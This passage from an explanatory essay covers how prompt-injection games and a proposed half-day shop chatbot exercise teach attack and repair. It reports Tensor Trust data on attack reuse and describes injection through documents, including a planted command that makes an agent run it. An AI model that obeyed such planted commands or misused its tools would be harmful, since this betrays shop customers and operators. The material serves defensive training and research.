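| The attack succeeded against her | 10.0% |
| It failed, but the model revealed her access code | 7.4% |
| Near miss: the reply began with "access granted" but continued | 1.0% |
| It failed in any other way | 0.72% |
| The matched text never reached her | 0.03% |

Players therefore mainly copied the attacks that had beaten them. Of the reuse of successful attacks over two weeks, 81% happened within the first day.

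Players also repaired their defences. The owner returned to the game within a week in only 27% of the 12,531 breaches with enough later data. When owners returned, they changed their defence in 78% of cases, tried the attack or a close variant on their own defence in 42%, and used it against somebody else in 45%. Only 21% of all 12,531 breaches led to a changed defence.

The repairs appear to have worked, at least in part. The researchers grouped attacks with very similar wording into families. After a player changed her defence, attacks from the family that had beaten her became 24.5 percentage points less successful against her, relative to their success against other defenders over the same period. The plausible range is about 13 to 36 points. The estimate is based on only 203 breaches, because the family had to have attacked both the player and others before and after the change. This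 was not a controlled experiment, since players chose when to change their defences and attackers chose whether to come back.

### Learning or copying?

A player can paste an attack into another account without knowing why it works. The study's main measure counts only texts with the same wording, and 64% of the reused attacks matched character for character. Chen and colleagues call reuse "an observable trace of learning rather than learning itself". They also can't tell whether a player opened the record of an attack, only that it was available to her.

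Copied attacks succeeded more often than original ones. Texts that a player had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in one part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. As at IIT Madras, a high score may show only that a player can recognise a good attack.

But some players did more than copy attacks. After a successful attack, they were about 2.5 percentage points more likely than after a failed one to send a variant that nobody had used before. They also often tried the attack on their own defence, usually after changing the defence. The shop's consultant does much the same when she repeats an attack after a repair.

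The results for defence suggest that many repairs were narrow. After players changed their defence, the exact text that had beaten them still worked in 36% of attempts, down from 86% before, a fall of 47.4 percentage points relative to other defenders. When the researchers defined an attack family more loosely than in their main analysis, the relative fall was only 16.5 points. The comparison is rough because each definition draws on a different set of breaches, but it fits a pattern in which players block the attack they saw and remain exposed to similar ones.

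A fair test of learning should use a chatbot the player hasn't seen. If she can only repeat an old attack or block its exact wording, her skill will be of little use on a new one.

### From the game to the job

| | Typical attack game | Test of the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a secret that the organisers have hidden | Find harms that somebody first has to think of |
| Scoring | Instant and automatic | A tool log for refunds, human judgement for abuse or misleading answers |
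| Way in | The player's own messages | Messages, comments, delivery notes and the ordinary software |
| Permission | Comes with the game | The tester has to get it from the shop, and for some tests from suppliers |
| After a success | The next level | A report, a repair and another test |
| Honest customers | Usually absent | Must still get help |

Gandalf sets the target, so a player never has to decide what is worth attacking. On the shop's chatbot, she might spend her first hour extracting the system prompt, a low priority for the shop, and never ask an ordinary question about returns.

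Instant scoring can also teach players to discard near misses. Chen and colleagues had a research assistant read a sample of near misses without knowing the purpose of the study, and 98% of the replies appeared to grant access at least partly. Players still reused near-miss attacks about as rarely as outright failures, because those attacks had earned no money. In a real test, a near miss may be an important finding. If the chatbot promises a £120 refund but never requests one, the tool log shows no payment, yet a customer may rely on the promise and the shop may have to honour it.

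In most games, the player types the attack directly. Agent Breaker and Gray Swan's contests include attacks through documents and web pages, so they prepare players better for attacks through the shop's help-page comments. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a Portland State University course in which students also build their own applications before attacking similar ones. In one task, a document about a Pokémon contains an attacker's command, written in the format that the AI agent uses for its own actions. When a user asks about the Pokémon, the agent retrieves the document and runs the command.

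The students also learn to fix a vulnerable agent by limiting its tool with ordinary code. They start with an agent that can run any database command, including one that deletes a table. They then study a version that can run only one kind of lookup and accepts only letters and digits in a username. A player who only ever tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password could easily miss this lesson. The paper describes a curriculum, so it is better evidence that such a course is feasible than that students remember what it teaches.

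Games teach some things that apply to real products. A player who gets past Gandalf's filters learns that a list of forbidden words won't stop somebody who can rephrase. She also learns to treat a refusal as information and try again. Toyer and colleagues tried attacks from Tensor Trust on other companies' applications and told the providers what they had found. They believe the game's data includes many ways to make such applications misbehave. This is evidence about the attacks rather than the players, who still have to recognise where an attack might work in an unfamiliar product.

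### Do games train attackers?

A game that displays successful attacks could help people who have little skill of their own, since copied attacks work better than original ones. Chen and colleagues cite user studies in which people with little technical background learned to write effective jailbreaks. They also cite research by Leukfeldt and Bekkers, which found that some young people get into criminal hacking through gaming communities, where they meet others who hack.

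In Tensor Trust, being attacked rarely led players to start attacking others. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had been attacked before their first attack, and six made that first attack with a text they had received. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among those who had made 50 or more attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Successful attacks therefore spread mainly among people who were already attacking.

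Everyone in Tensor Trust was allowed to attack, and the money was imaginary. The game's records can't show whether any player later used an attack against a real company, or what would have happened to the same people if they had never played.

Heverin argues that his pupils became more responsible as their skills grew. One worried about what a malicious person could do with the same methods. Another said she was "very ethical, so everything is okay". These comments are encouraging, but the pupils made them to their own teacher, and good intentions are not permission. The school's leaders approved the project and parents signed consent forms, but the paper mentions no permission from the companies whose models the pupils attacked. One of those models was Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, requires prior authorisation for jailbreaks.

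On this evidence, games may make some people better at attacking, but we can't say whether they lead to more crime. The risk seems easier to justify when players attack purpose-built targets, learn whose permission they would need elsewhere and practise repairs as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisers describe the technique behind a successful attack without reproducing its text, or release the text only after the owner has changed the defence. They present these as ideas to test, because withholding the text may also slow repairs.

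### A half-day exercise on the shop's chatbot

A shop can use its test copy, with invented customers and dummy tools, to give staff the practice that most games leave out. The exercise below is an untested suggestion. It takes four hours and suits eight people working in pairs, ideally with a programmer in each. Every pair needs its own copy and search index.

Before the day, the trainer plants four faults:

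- The order lookup returns any test customer's record.
- The £50 refund limit exists only in the system prompt.
- The search program copies comments from the help pages.
- An outdated help page gives customers 90 days for returns, when the correct limit is 30.

Only two of these faults require prompt injection. Participants can find the first by changing an order number, and the last by asking an honest question and comparing the answer with the current policy.

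| Time | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:20 | First written test | A mark for each person |
| 09:20–09:45 | Obtain authorisation | Corrected rules of engagement |
| 09:45–10:45 | Attack the test copy | Saved conversations and tool logs |
| 10:45–11:00 | Break | |
| 11:00–11:30 | Report the faults | One page per fault |
| 11:30–12:10 | Repair | A change to the code, data or system prompt |
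| 12:10–12:40 | Retest another pair's repair | A list of what passed and failed |
| 12:40–13:00 | Second written test | Another mark for each person |

For the authorisation task, the trainer hands out a flawed draft that lists the payment company's live system as a target, promises protection on behalf of the cloud company and names nobody who can stop the test. Participants correct the draft and explain whose agreement each method would need. The trainer plays the director and refuses to sign until the mistakes are gone. The role-play signature doesn't authorise any real testing, so the real director must have approved the exercise beforehand. Participants attack only the shop's own rules and don't attempt jailbreaks for forbidden content, so the exercise doesn't need the model provider's approval.

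During the attack hour, each pair spends at least 15 minutes acting as ordinary customers and 15 minutes testing text in comments and delivery notes. The pairs then exchange reports. If another pair can't reproduce a fault from the report alone, the writers have to identify what they omitted. A report for the rest of the company can explain how the attack works and what harm it could cause, while the exact text stays in the restricted test records.

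Each pair repairs the fault it considers most serious and explains its choice. People who can't program can choose from changes the trainer has prepared, such as a limit in the refund function or an extra sentence in the system prompt. They should discover that the sentence is quicker to add but easier to get round. The retesting pair sends the original attack, some rewordings and several honest requests, so a chatbot that refuses everybody fails. A repair that depends on the model needs many more repeat tests than fit into half an hour, so testing will have to continue later.

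### Measuring whether it worked

The written tests should describe chatbots that the participants haven't seen. One might be a library's chatbot that renews loans and cancels fines, and another a hotel's chatbot that changes bookings. In 20 minutes, each person answers four questions worth five marks each:

- Whose permission would this test need?
- Which harms would you test first, and by what routes?
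- How would you decide whether an attack had succeeded?
- How would you repair this fault, and how would you check the repair?

Half the participants take the library test first and half take the hotel test first, so that an easier second test doesn't look like progress. The trainer writes the marking guide in advance, and someone else marks the tests without knowing which ones came first. Participants also predict their own mark before each test. If their predictions rise by six marks and their real marks by one, the exercise has mostly made them more confident.

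The trainer scores attacking and building separately, counting how many of the four faults each pair found and how many of its reports another pair could reproduce, then checking whether its repair stopped the attack without turning away honest customers. Participants may use an AI assistant if they save its logs. One question about enjoyment is enough, and the shop should keep the answer separate from the scores. *AEGIS* (2026) provides a questionnaire that others may reuse to evaluate large cyber defence exercises, but questionnaires of this kind mainly record what people think they learned.

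To find out whether the exercise teaches more than a game does, an organisation needs a comparison group. It could randomly assign half its volunteers to the exercise and half to an attack game for the same four hours. Both groups would take the same written tests, and the players could do the exercise later. With eight people in each group and marks that typically vary by about three out of 20, a difference of less than about three marks between the groups could easily be chance. A small shop can use the results to see who needs more practice, but only a larger organisation, or several shops together, could reliably compare the two methods.

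Everyone should take a third test six weeks later, on another unfamiliar chatbot. Part of it can check whether people notice a danger without being told to look for one. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes a classroom study in which researchers gave programming students a coding assistant secretly set up to suggest insecure code, and watched whether the students checked its suggestions. Without mentioning security, the shop could ask each participant to comment on a plan to let its chatbot change delivery addresses. In a good answer, the participant would ask what stops a thief from redirecting another customer's order.
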